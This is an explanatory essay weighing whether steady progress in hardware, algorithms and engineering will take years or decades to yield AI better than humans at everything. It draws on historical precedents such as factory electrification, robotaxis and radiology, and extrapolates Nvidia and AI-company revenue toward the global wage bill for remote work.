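# The case that steady progress in hardware, algorithms and engineering will take decades to produce AI better than humans at everything

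## The question and the two positions

Artificial intelligence improves as chip makers produce faster and cheaper processors, researchers find methods that get more out of each processor, and engineers make the resulting systems fail less often. Informed opinion varies widely on how long this must go on before AI does everything better than people. At the two extremes cited in Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought two or three years might be enough, while the economist William Nordhaus allowed for more than a hundred.

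Much of the current debate lies between those extremes. On the gradual view, steady progress will take decades to produce AI better than humans at every task. On the compounding view, steady progress can reach that point within years, because AI increasingly does the research that improves AI. Neither view predicts that progress will halt. The meaning of "short" and "long" timelines has also changed. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord, following an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years. Many people whose timelines are now considered long would give about that figure.

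### Three dates

The question "When will AI be better than us at everything?" can refer to three different dates, which can be far apart. The capability date is when AI systems can do every task, whatever the expense. The cost date is when they can do so at a price that competes with human wages. The replacement date is when they have taken over the work.

Suppose an AI system can settle any claim that an insurance clerk can, but it costs $200 a claim and the clerk costs $40. The capability date for that job has passed, but the cost date has not. A year later, the price falls to $10. The clerk may still keep the job for years, because the insurer has to connect the system to its records, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

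Two standard definitions both require AI to compete with humans on cost, but they differ in scope. High-level machine intelligence, the term used in surveys of AI researchers, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", including physical tasks such as plumbing and surgery. Full automation of remote work requires only that AI can do, at competitive cost, every job that a person can do from a computer. Some forecasters lower this threshold to 99% of current fully remote jobs. Since remote work is only part of all work, an argument that its automation is decades away is also an argument that high-level machine intelligence is at least as far off. But an argument that high-level machine intelligence is decades away doesn't show the same for remote work, which could be automated within a few years while robots still struggled to climb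 stairs.

The same forecast can give very different impressions depending on whether a reader looks at its dates for jobs or for laboratory systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge jobs. He also gives even odds that the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, will last less than ten years. His median estimate for the time from AI intelligent enough for those jobs to AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is four years. He therefore expects, in most of the futures he considers, that superhuman systems will exist before human-level ones have finished spreading through the economy.

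The same confusion affects the wider debate. Amodei forecasts what AI systems will be able to do. Erdil forecasts the full automation of remote work, which is nominally a cost date. But he measures progress towards it by the AI industry's revenue, which reflects work that customers have bought, so his estimate leans towards a replacement date.

### Compute, efficiency and elasticity

Both arguments depend on a few concepts from computing and economics. In AI, "compute" means the calculations that chips perform. Developers use training compute to build a model and inference compute to run it each time somebody gives it work. Training might occupy a large data centre for three months, but the finished model can then produce an answer in a few seconds on a few chips.

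Inference compute limits how many AI workers a company can run at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If an AI system uses 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day, that is enough for 20 million artificial researchers. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

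Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If last year's method took 1,000 chips to train a model that passes some exam, and this year's takes 250 for the same length of time, efficiency has risen fourfold. The developer can train the same model with fewer chips or use all 1,000 to train a better model.

Elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. If a laboratory takes on 10% more researchers and its output of useful ideas rises by 5%, the elasticity of ideas with respect to researchers is about 0.5.

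Much of the dispute depends on a different quantity, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Drivers and taxis hardly substitute for each other at all, so a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. A less extreme case is a laboratory whose output depends equally on researchers and computing power. If the number of researchers grows a millionfold while computing power stays fixed, the effect on output depends on the elasticity. In the formula economists usually use, an elasticity of 1 makes output the square root of the product of the two inputs, so output rises a thousandfold. An elasticity of 0.5 makes output their harmonic mean, which never quite doubles however many researchers join, because the fixed computing power limits it.

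### Why steady growth can be fast

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Savings that earn 7% a year, for example, double about every ten years. Such growth can naturally be called steady because the percentage rate never changes. Whether it is slow depends only on the doubling time and how much the quantity has to grow.

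Suppose AI must become about 1,000 times better on some measure, which takes ten doublings, before it can do everything. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one or even the right measure.

| How the doubling time changes | Total time if the first doubling takes 4 months | Total time if the first doubling takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes twice as long as the last (straight-line growth) | 341 years | 1,023 years |
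| Each takes 43% longer than the last | 27 years | 80 years |
| All take the same time (constant exponential growth) | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Each takes 24% less time than the last | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

The 43% case matches the slowdown that Erdil finds most plausible for AI revenue, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at every doubling. The 24% case uses the rate at which doublings would shorten in an illustrative calculation by Chan and colleagues for fully automated AI research. With the same starting pace and the same distance to cover, the 43% case takes 27 years and the 24% case takes 16 months.

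With a constant four-month doubling time, the gap closes in a little over three years, even without a feedback loop. A gradualist who expects steady progress to take decades must therefore also assume a longer doubling time, a much larger gap or a slowdown. Erdil accepts this. He thinks unbroken exponential growth in revenue would imply full automation of remote work in about eight years, and his own estimate is longer because he expects growth to slow. It is also possible to hold short timelines without believing in an intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's basic case for its dates extrapolates existing exponential trends, and Alexander treats self-improvement as a reason AI might come even sooner.

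### The gradual view

The case for decades has four premises.

1. The inputs to AI progress, above all money and computing power, will grow more slowly than they have in recent years.
2. The tasks that AI cannot yet do are harder than the ones it has already learned.
3. Automating AI research will not free it from its bottlenecks, since experiments still need computing power and data.
4. Making systems reliable, and getting people and firms to adopt them, takes a long time.

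The claim about harder tasks draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers easily surpass people at things the human brain didn't evolve to do well, such as arithmetic, but do poorly at things it did evolve to do. Erdil infers that AI's advantage in speed and cost will shrink as it moves from short pieces of writing or code to long jobs with many steps. An AI system that could do a manager's job might at first cost as much as the manager.

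The earlier premises depend on the one about bottlenecks. If AI could multiply research progress by itself, a slowdown in spending would matter much less, and AI might soon manage the hard tasks. Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that it could. A researcher's job is as full of messy detail as other remote work. Large numbers of artificial researchers would soon run short of data and of computing power for their experiments. And most of the important software advances seem to work only at large scales of computing power, so there is no reason to expect software to keep improving at its present rate if computing power stops growing. He concedes that these arguments are "not very strong", and he gives about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*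 (2026) takes the related position that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

Erdil expects an eventual feedback loop through the whole economy, as AI-driven output pays for more chips, data and factories. He thinks this loop can begin only once AI has already automated much of ordinary work, so it won't make that automation arrive sooner. In April 2025, his median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten.

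In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case mainly on reliability and adoption, and compare AI to electricity and the internet. In slides of the same title, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He divides the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, firms build products on it, early users adopt them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage is slowed by different things, such as the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably, or the time people need to learn new tools.

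Their "decades" is therefore mainly a replacement date. In September 2025, the two wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow impacts even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. But slow adoption can also hold back capability. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay from Second Thoughts, explains that if developers can learn some lessons only from systems in real use, each round of improvement has to wait until the previous one has spread. Without that dependence, slow adoption would not delay the capability date.

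In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. Even then, he said, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The economist Robin Hanson is far more pessimistic about the pace than any of them. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he says artificial general intelligence will probably arrive no earlier than 2150, arguing that people are bad at judging how much progress remains. In an older interview, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he estimated that it would take at least a century and perhaps several.

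### The compounding view

Three premises carry the opposing argument.

1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. Better AI does more of that research, and does it faster, so each generation of systems enlarges the workforce that builds the next.
3. This loop outruns diminishing returns: research labour grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The last of these corresponds to the formal requirement that r, the returns to research effort, be greater than 1. A loop alone proves little, since technologies have helped to build their successors before. Better chips, for instance, run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. Faster tools speed up only the part of the research that people don't do themselves, so each improvement speeds up more of the whole as AI takes over more tasks. They focus on software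 because developers can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas the need for factories and construction usually delays better hardware by years.

They list obstacles that a gradualist would recognize, including diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs lasting months. They judge that the loop could overcome these obstacles, but call their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

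The compounding view leads to AI better than humans at every task only if skill at AI research also carries over to everything else, an assumption its supporters do not always state. Chan and colleagues themselves allow that systems could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they become superhuman in general. In that case, even after a runaway improvement in software, high-level machine intelligence would still be some way off, because it must also be able to do the work of plumbers and surgeons.

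People in this camp make claims of different strengths. Chan and colleagues, a group of more than twenty that includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in September 2026 that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that an explosive acceleration could follow. They give no date for AI that is better than humans at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, as neither here yet nor inevitable. Amodei went further in early 2025. Forethought quotes him as expecting that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that what he called a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario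 *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as his median estimate for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

However, Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, which includes 2045, the year Erdil's median implies. Erdil, in turn, thinks a ten-year wait is quite possible. They are forecasting slightly different things, but they disagree about how to distribute probability over much the same years.

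### Where the arguments collide

The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI research itself will be automated early or late relative to other jobs. Chan and colleagues expect it to be early because the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have both the data and the motive to automate it. Erdil expects AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. If he is right, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research will start too late to greatly shorten the wait for AI that is better than humans at everything.

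If it does start early, what happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Millions of artificial researchers will contribute a great deal if they can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, but if every promising idea needs a test on a scale close to that of the largest models, most of those researchers will have to wait for chips.

The camps also disagree about adoption. On the compounding view, the replacement date might come soon after the capability date. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a sufficiently able AI could manage its own adoption by doing the integration, security work and staff training that slow firms down today. AI as Normal Technology, by Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects this, arguing that many of the limits come from institutions and laws and that a better technical design would not remove them.

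## How long earlier technologies took

Much of the case that AI will take decades to become better than humans at everything rests on precedent. Electric motors, self-driving cars and software that reads medical scans all looked ready to take over some kind of work long before they did, and supporters of the gradual view expect the same of AI in general.

We can't infer from these three slow cases how often new technologies are slow, because nobody picked them at random. The economist Paul David brought factory electrification into the debate in 1990 to explain why computers were spreading through the economy with little visible effect on productivity. Self-driving cars and radiology entered it because well-known people had made confident predictions about them that failed. A list that started from successes would include chess. According to Second Thoughts, the program AlphaZero needed only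 three hours of training to play better than any human in history. The slow cases are more useful for finding out what caused the delays, since we can then ask whether the same causes apply to AI.

### The electric motor

Thomas Edison began to sell electric power in 1882, and a motor probably first drove factory machinery a year later. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Electric motors therefore took roughly 36 years to supply half of the mechanical power in American factories.

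*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories moved from steam power to electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each storey. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. When manufacturers first bought electric motors, they usually put one where the engine had been and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor let the mill draw power from a dam upriver but did not change the work inside.

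The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey buildings and shut down one department without stopping the others. David and Wright report that output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 that rate rose to more than 5% a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

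Manufacturers had been slow to electrify because power from the utilities became much cheaper only after 1914, and because owners had no reason to scrap steam-era plants that still worked. David and Wright attribute the boom that followed not only to the motor but also to the end of mass immigration from Europe, a 50 to 70% rise in industrial wages relative to prices within a decade, and good investment conditions. A historian measuring how long electrification took therefore can't cleanly separate the effects of the technology from the effects of these events.

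Firms can adopt AI without waiting for old buildings to wear out, a delay that slowed the spread of electric motors. A firm can open an account with an AI company in an afternoon, and the supplier can upgrade every customer overnight. But this does less to reduce the need for redesign. The first motors were also easy replacements for steam engines, and their owners gained little until they rearranged their factories. Gradualists expect the same of firms that add AI to their existing procedures.

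A better reply is that complements and substitutes spread at different speeds. A tool that makes workers more productive spreads only as fast as people learn to work with it, but a machine that does a worker's whole job can work to the same instructions and deadlines under the same manager, so the employer has much less to redesign. An illustrator may need years to master new drawing software, but her clients can stop commissioning her the week an image generator becomes good enough for them. If AI systems turn out to be substitutes of this kind, the history of the dynamo is a poor guide to how fast they will spread. This reply does not settle how long they will take to become good enough.

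### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi is a nearly perfect substitute for one with a human driver, since it uses the same roads, serves the same passengers and does all the driving. Even so, driverless taxis arrived later than Sergey Brin and Elon Musk predicted. In 2012 Brin, co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers only in 2025, in a small part of Austin and with an employee in each car.

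Some companies gave up on robotaxis. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022. A year later, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise pulled its fleet off the streets over its handling of the accident (Fortune, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise.

Waymo, by contrast, has grown fast. According to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, while it expanded from a couple of markets to 15. Weekly rides therefore doubled every six to nine months on average, depending on when in 2026 they passed 500,000. Sherwood News put the fleet at more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026)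 put it at 4,000 in October 2026 and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Waymo's safety record is also good, by its own figures. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 271 million miles without a driver in five American cities up to June 2026. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

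Other figures are less favourable. In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, predicted more than a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). In December, Infobae still put the number at more than 500,000. Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* gives an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, but nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. In November Waymo withdrew its cars from all American freeways after traffic incidents, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa,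 other U.S. cities*.

Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo still accounts for only roughly one mile in every 16,000. Its mileage would have to double about fourteen times to match what Americans drive now. That would take a little over nine years if it doubled every eight months, and fourteen years if it doubled every year.

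This history gives some support to both sides. Most of the delay came before the cars were good enough, and growth since then has been exponential, which broadly fits the argument about substitutes. But expanding the fleet still requires physical cars and local permission. Mawakana said that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. AI that does remote work needs chips rather than cars, and it may face fewer local rules.

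### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on AI for driving from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the long stretch between a convincing demonstration and a dependable product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine. At 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. Each further nine cuts failures to a tenth, and in his experience each takes about as much work as the last. He said the team got through perhaps two or three nines during his five years at Tesla.

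This explains why demonstrations mislead. A car that needs rescuing about once in every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration without a fault nine times out of ten, and the audience will reasonably conclude that the problem is nearly solved. But the human drivers in Waymo's comparison had an injury crash only once in about 265,000 miles. Counted by the mile, that is more than five nines of reliability, while the car has two, so its developers still have most of the nines to add.

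How far the example of self-driving cars carries over to other work depends on how reliable that work must be. An editor can fix a bad draft, and a programmer can run the code again, so an AI system that succeeds 90% or 99% of the time may already be worth paying for. Karpathy answered that serious software resembles driving more than people think, since one mistake can expose millions of users' data. He also pointed out that Waymo employs remote staff whom passengers never see, so some of the human work has moved out of the car rather than disappeared.

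The rule is one engineer's rule of thumb, and it supports the gradual view less clearly than its usual use suggests. If each extra nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of work, failures fall exponentially as the work accumulates, and doing the work faster brings the nines sooner. On the compounding view, AI would do that work. But some of the work is waiting for rare events. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Even at 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo needs years of driving to measure precisely how its cars compare on deaths, and a million extra engineers would not shorten that by much unless they could replace road testing with a simulation that regulators trusted.

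### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten years.

Hospitals kept hiring radiologists after Hinton's forecast. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400, 55% more than when Hinton made the forecast. Deena Mousa found in Works in Progress the same year that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. By then regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for use with medical scans.

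Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the tools look for a single condition, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover what one radiologist looks for. Many of the tools perform worse on scans from hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, and the rest talking to doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching. Doctors also order more scans when they become quicker to read.

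Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly. He had meant only the analysis of images, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast was about when software would be able to read scans, whereas the employment figures concern when it would replace radiologists. The figures refute the advice to stop training radiologists. They are weaker evidence about how quickly software learned to read scans, and weaker still about AI in general, because a tool that detects one condition complements a radiologist. A system that could also write the report, question the surgeon and notice that somebody had ordered the wrong scan would be closer to a substitute, but no hospital had one in the years these figures cover.

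### Invention, products and diffusion

The four stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offer a general explanation for such delays, because each stage has its own speed.

Invention can be very fast when a system can test itself. AlphaZero had the rules of chess and could play millions of games against itself on a computer. Waymo's cars improved through the same kind of loop, in which better driving produced data that improved the driving further, but each round required field trials on real streets, and the process took two decades. Product development is similarly slow whenever it depends on lessons from real use, and diffusion is even slower.

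Organizations adopt AI last for uses that put people's safety or liberty at risk. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee every condition it will meet, so hospitals and courts need a long record of results before they can rely on one. Second Thoughts relays Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool that the medical software company Epic made to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave, for purposes such as bail decisions. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots.

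They doubt that diffusion has sped up much since the personal computer. Surveys in 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and most people used chatbots so little that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

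Besides the suggestion that a capable AI could ease its own adoption, Second Thoughts argues that a few start-ups or lightly regulated countries could adopt AI first and drive slower competitors out of business, as Uber did to taxi firms when it ignored the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that liability, regulation and customers' fear of accidents would restrain early adopters too. But they expect people to remain in charge of AI systems partly because they think people should, and a government or company that disagreed could make their forecast wrong even if their evidence about the past is right.

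The argument is weakest where developers can test an invention without releasing it. AI companies can do much of their research this way, running an experiment, scoring the result and starting another without waiting for a customer. That may be why Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement.

### More researchers for the same progress

The precedents so far concern the use of technology, but Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied its invention in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the amount of research. They measured that amount by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

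Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. From 1971 to 2014 the number grew by about 35% a year, with little change in the rate. The four economists measured the research behind this growth by adding up the relevant spending of Intel, other chip makers and their equipment suppliers. By 2014, the same doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it every ten years. They found similar declines in the productivity of crop-yield and medical research. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

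A gradualist would conclude that exponential progress can look smooth even when sustaining it takes rapidly growing effort. If AI progress also depends on inputs that multiply every few years, it will slow when companies can no longer afford the increases.

Computers have long helped engineers design better chips, yet research productivity still fell. Supporters of the compounding view reply that the computers only assisted researchers, and that the number of researchers depended on how many people firms could hire and did not rise automatically as chips improved.

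Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. One doubling of researchers was therefore enough for roughly five doublings of the transistor count, which puts r, the returns to research effort, at about 5 for chips, well above the threshold of 1. If every doubling of the transistor count had also doubled the effective number of researchers, research effort would have grown far faster than was needed to keep the pace constant, and progress would have accelerated.

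For the economy as a whole, the answer is the opposite. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that, to keep growth constant, research effort must double about three times for each doubling of productivity, which puts r at about a third. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with either view, because the outcome depends on how fast it falls relative to the progress made. That rate differs so much between fields that neither figure can simply be applied to AI software. The calculation for chips also leaves out factories, which an automated designer would still have had to wait for.

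### Automation across all jobs

Readers may suspect that famous cases were chosen to make a point. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) avoids this problem by covering nearly every kind of job in the United States. It uses O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, in which experts rate jobs on hundreds of features, including how automated they are. The database provided 1,505 reports on the automation of 832 types of job between 1999 and 2019.

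They reasoned that if a new kind of automation had arrived, it should have changed how much automation there was, or which jobs had it. They tested how well various measures predicted each job's level of automation, and whether the best predictors changed over the twenty years. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to future automation together explained about 15% of the variation between jobs. A set of 25 ordinary job features explained about 55%. The best single predictor was whether a machine set the pace of the work, a link that would already have made sense in 1920.

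Neither the average level of automation nor the job features that predicted it changed significantly. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or employment. The main change was that jobs' features came to suit automation better, enough to raise predicted automation by about a third of a standard deviation. A rise of that size would move a job from the middle of the ranking to about the 63rd percentile. Hanson suggests in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, that this happened gradually, as neighbouring tasks became automated.

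The finding about average levels is less secure than the one about predictors because experts' standards may have drifted, as Hanson concedes in Overcoming Bias' *Automation*. An office that counted as "highly automated" in 1999 might have seemed only moderately automated in 2019, so automation could have risen greatly without raising the ratings. Such drift would be less likely to hide a change in which jobs were automated, unless it affected some jobs more than others.

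A 2022 article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked employment in the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as doomed, from 1999 onward and with official projections to 2029. It found little sign of a general acceleration in job losses or of a break with earlier trends.

Scholl and Hanson's original data end three years before ChatGPT. Hanson added in May 2025 that, according to Scholl, five more years of data change the results little. That is evidence against a broad automation revolution having begun by the early 2020s, and it fits the gradual view well. It is much weaker evidence about the compounding view, on which AI research would be the first job to change. A few thousand people at a handful of companies do most of that work at the frontier, and they could automate nearly all of it before average automation across 832 types of job changed at all.

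## Extrapolating AI revenue to the wages of human workers

Studies of earlier technologies help explain why automation can be slow, but they don't show when AI will be able to do people's work. To estimate a date, a forecaster has to choose a measurable quantity, decide how high it must rise before AI can do that work, and guess whether its growth will last. In April 2025 Erdil did this with the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The result is one of the main reasons for his median estimate of 20 years. He also gets a similar figure by comparing the computing power of chips with that of human brains.

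### From chip sales to a wage bill

Many people expect AI to take over remote work soon because it has improved so much in five years that little seems left to do. Erdil points out that they are already extrapolating a trend in a quantity nobody has defined. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over, and nobody knows how impressive a system must seem before it can do most jobs. Workers' share of American income is measurable, but extrapolating its trend would put automation a century or more away.

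Revenue at least reflects what customers think AI is worth to them. Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies and other buyers as well as AI laboratories.

Erdil then estimates the annual revenue at which AI will have automated remote work. American workers receive about 60% of the country's GDP, and he cites an estimate by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages. Wages for these jobs therefore come to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces around a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion for the world. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

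### Three curves

Nvidia (2025) had revenue of $39.3 billion in the quarter to 26 January 2025, the latest available when Erdil wrote. That is an annual rate of about $157 billion, which must double about seven times to reach $20 trillion.

If AI revenue doubles every year, it will match the wages of human workers in seven years. Erdil's fit to Nvidia's past revenue gives seven to eight years. But he also noticed that Nvidia's growth had been linear since early 2023, with the company adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that rate, matching human wages would take about 250 years, which he considers much too pessimistic.

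The forecast Erdil finds most plausible lies in between. In it, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next six take 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, making 26 years in total. He thinks any reasonable allowance for a slowdown, not just 30%, leads to a wait of decades.

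His example of such a slowdown is what followed the dotcom boom. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. Today it is still below $10 trillion. After adjusting for inflation, he counts at most two doublings since 2000.

That is one industry, and Erdil chose it because it slowed down, so it isn't evidence of how often fast-growing industries slow down. But it does show that a slowdown may come with little warning. Internet revenue kept up its pace through the 1990s, rather than losing 30% of its growth rate with each doubling, and then its growth slowed about tenfold.

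### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier and equivalent to about $463 billion a year. The table compares this annual rate with the three curves, each starting from $157 billion in January 2025.

| Curve | Annualised revenue in October 2026 | Growth over the previous year | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
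|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | $529 billion | 100% | 2032 |
| Growth falls 30% with each doubling | $452 billion | 71% | 2051 |
| Straight line | $297 billion | 37% | after 2270 |
| Actual result | $463 billion | 103% | |

The straight-line forecast has been badly wrong. Erdil's preferred curve has predicted the level of revenue best, with an error of about 2%, but it also predicted that growth would be slowing by now, and growth has sped up. In October 2025 Nvidia's annualised revenue was $228 billion, much closer to the straight line's $217 billion than to the $264 billion that annual doubling would have produced. Anyone who tested the forecast then would have thought Erdil too optimistic about AI, but revenue more than doubled over the next twelve months.

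Revenue must double about 5.4 times to grow from $463 billion to $20 trillion. If it doubles every year, that takes about five years, so revenue still reaches $20 trillion in 2032. If each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last, it takes about 14 years, which moves the date from 2051 to about 2040.

The date moves from 2051 to 2040, even though revenue is almost where the old curve predicted, because the new calculation starts again with a doubling time of one year. On the old curve, doublings should already be taking 17 months. The 2040 date assumes that the slowdown is still coming but late, so a forecaster who thinks the past year was an exception can keep 2051.

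The choice of target also matters more if growth slows. If the true wage bill is $10 trillion or $40 trillion, AI revenue would reach it only one year earlier or later under constant doubling. On the slowing curve, the estimate would change from 14 years to 9 or 21 years, respectively.

Nineteen months of data since Erdil's article is too little to show which curve is right. His preferred curve and constant doubling still differ by only about 15% in revenue, although they reach the target almost two decades apart. Even a longer record of doubling might not show that it will continue, since an analyst of internet companies in 1999 could have pointed to nine years of it.

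Nvidia itself expects slower growth. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia forecasts a 75% rise in revenue in the financial year ending in January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of about 70%. At that rate, revenue would double in 15 months. Nvidia forecasts about $130 billion for the next quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

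The slowdown may come from limited supply rather than weak demand. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia's growth depends partly on how fast its suppliers can expand. The company also plans to raise prices next year to cover higher costs. Some of its future growth will therefore come from those higher prices, which would bring revenue closer to $20 trillion without any more work getting done.

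### What the AI companies earn

Nvidia's customers buy chips because they expect to earn money with them later. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a closer measure of what people now pay for AI's work, but the figures are less reliable than Nvidia's and are not calculated the same way.

| Company and date (2026) | Annualised revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 September | about $71 billion | disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing |
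| Anthropic, 31 October | about $81 billion | disclosed in the same process |
| OpenAI, end of September | about $50 billion | press reports of investor documents; OpenAI declined to comment |
| OpenAI, end of September, by a method closer to Anthropic's | $68 to $70 billion | press reports; unconfirmed |
| OpenAI, end of November | about $50 billion | press report; unconfirmed |

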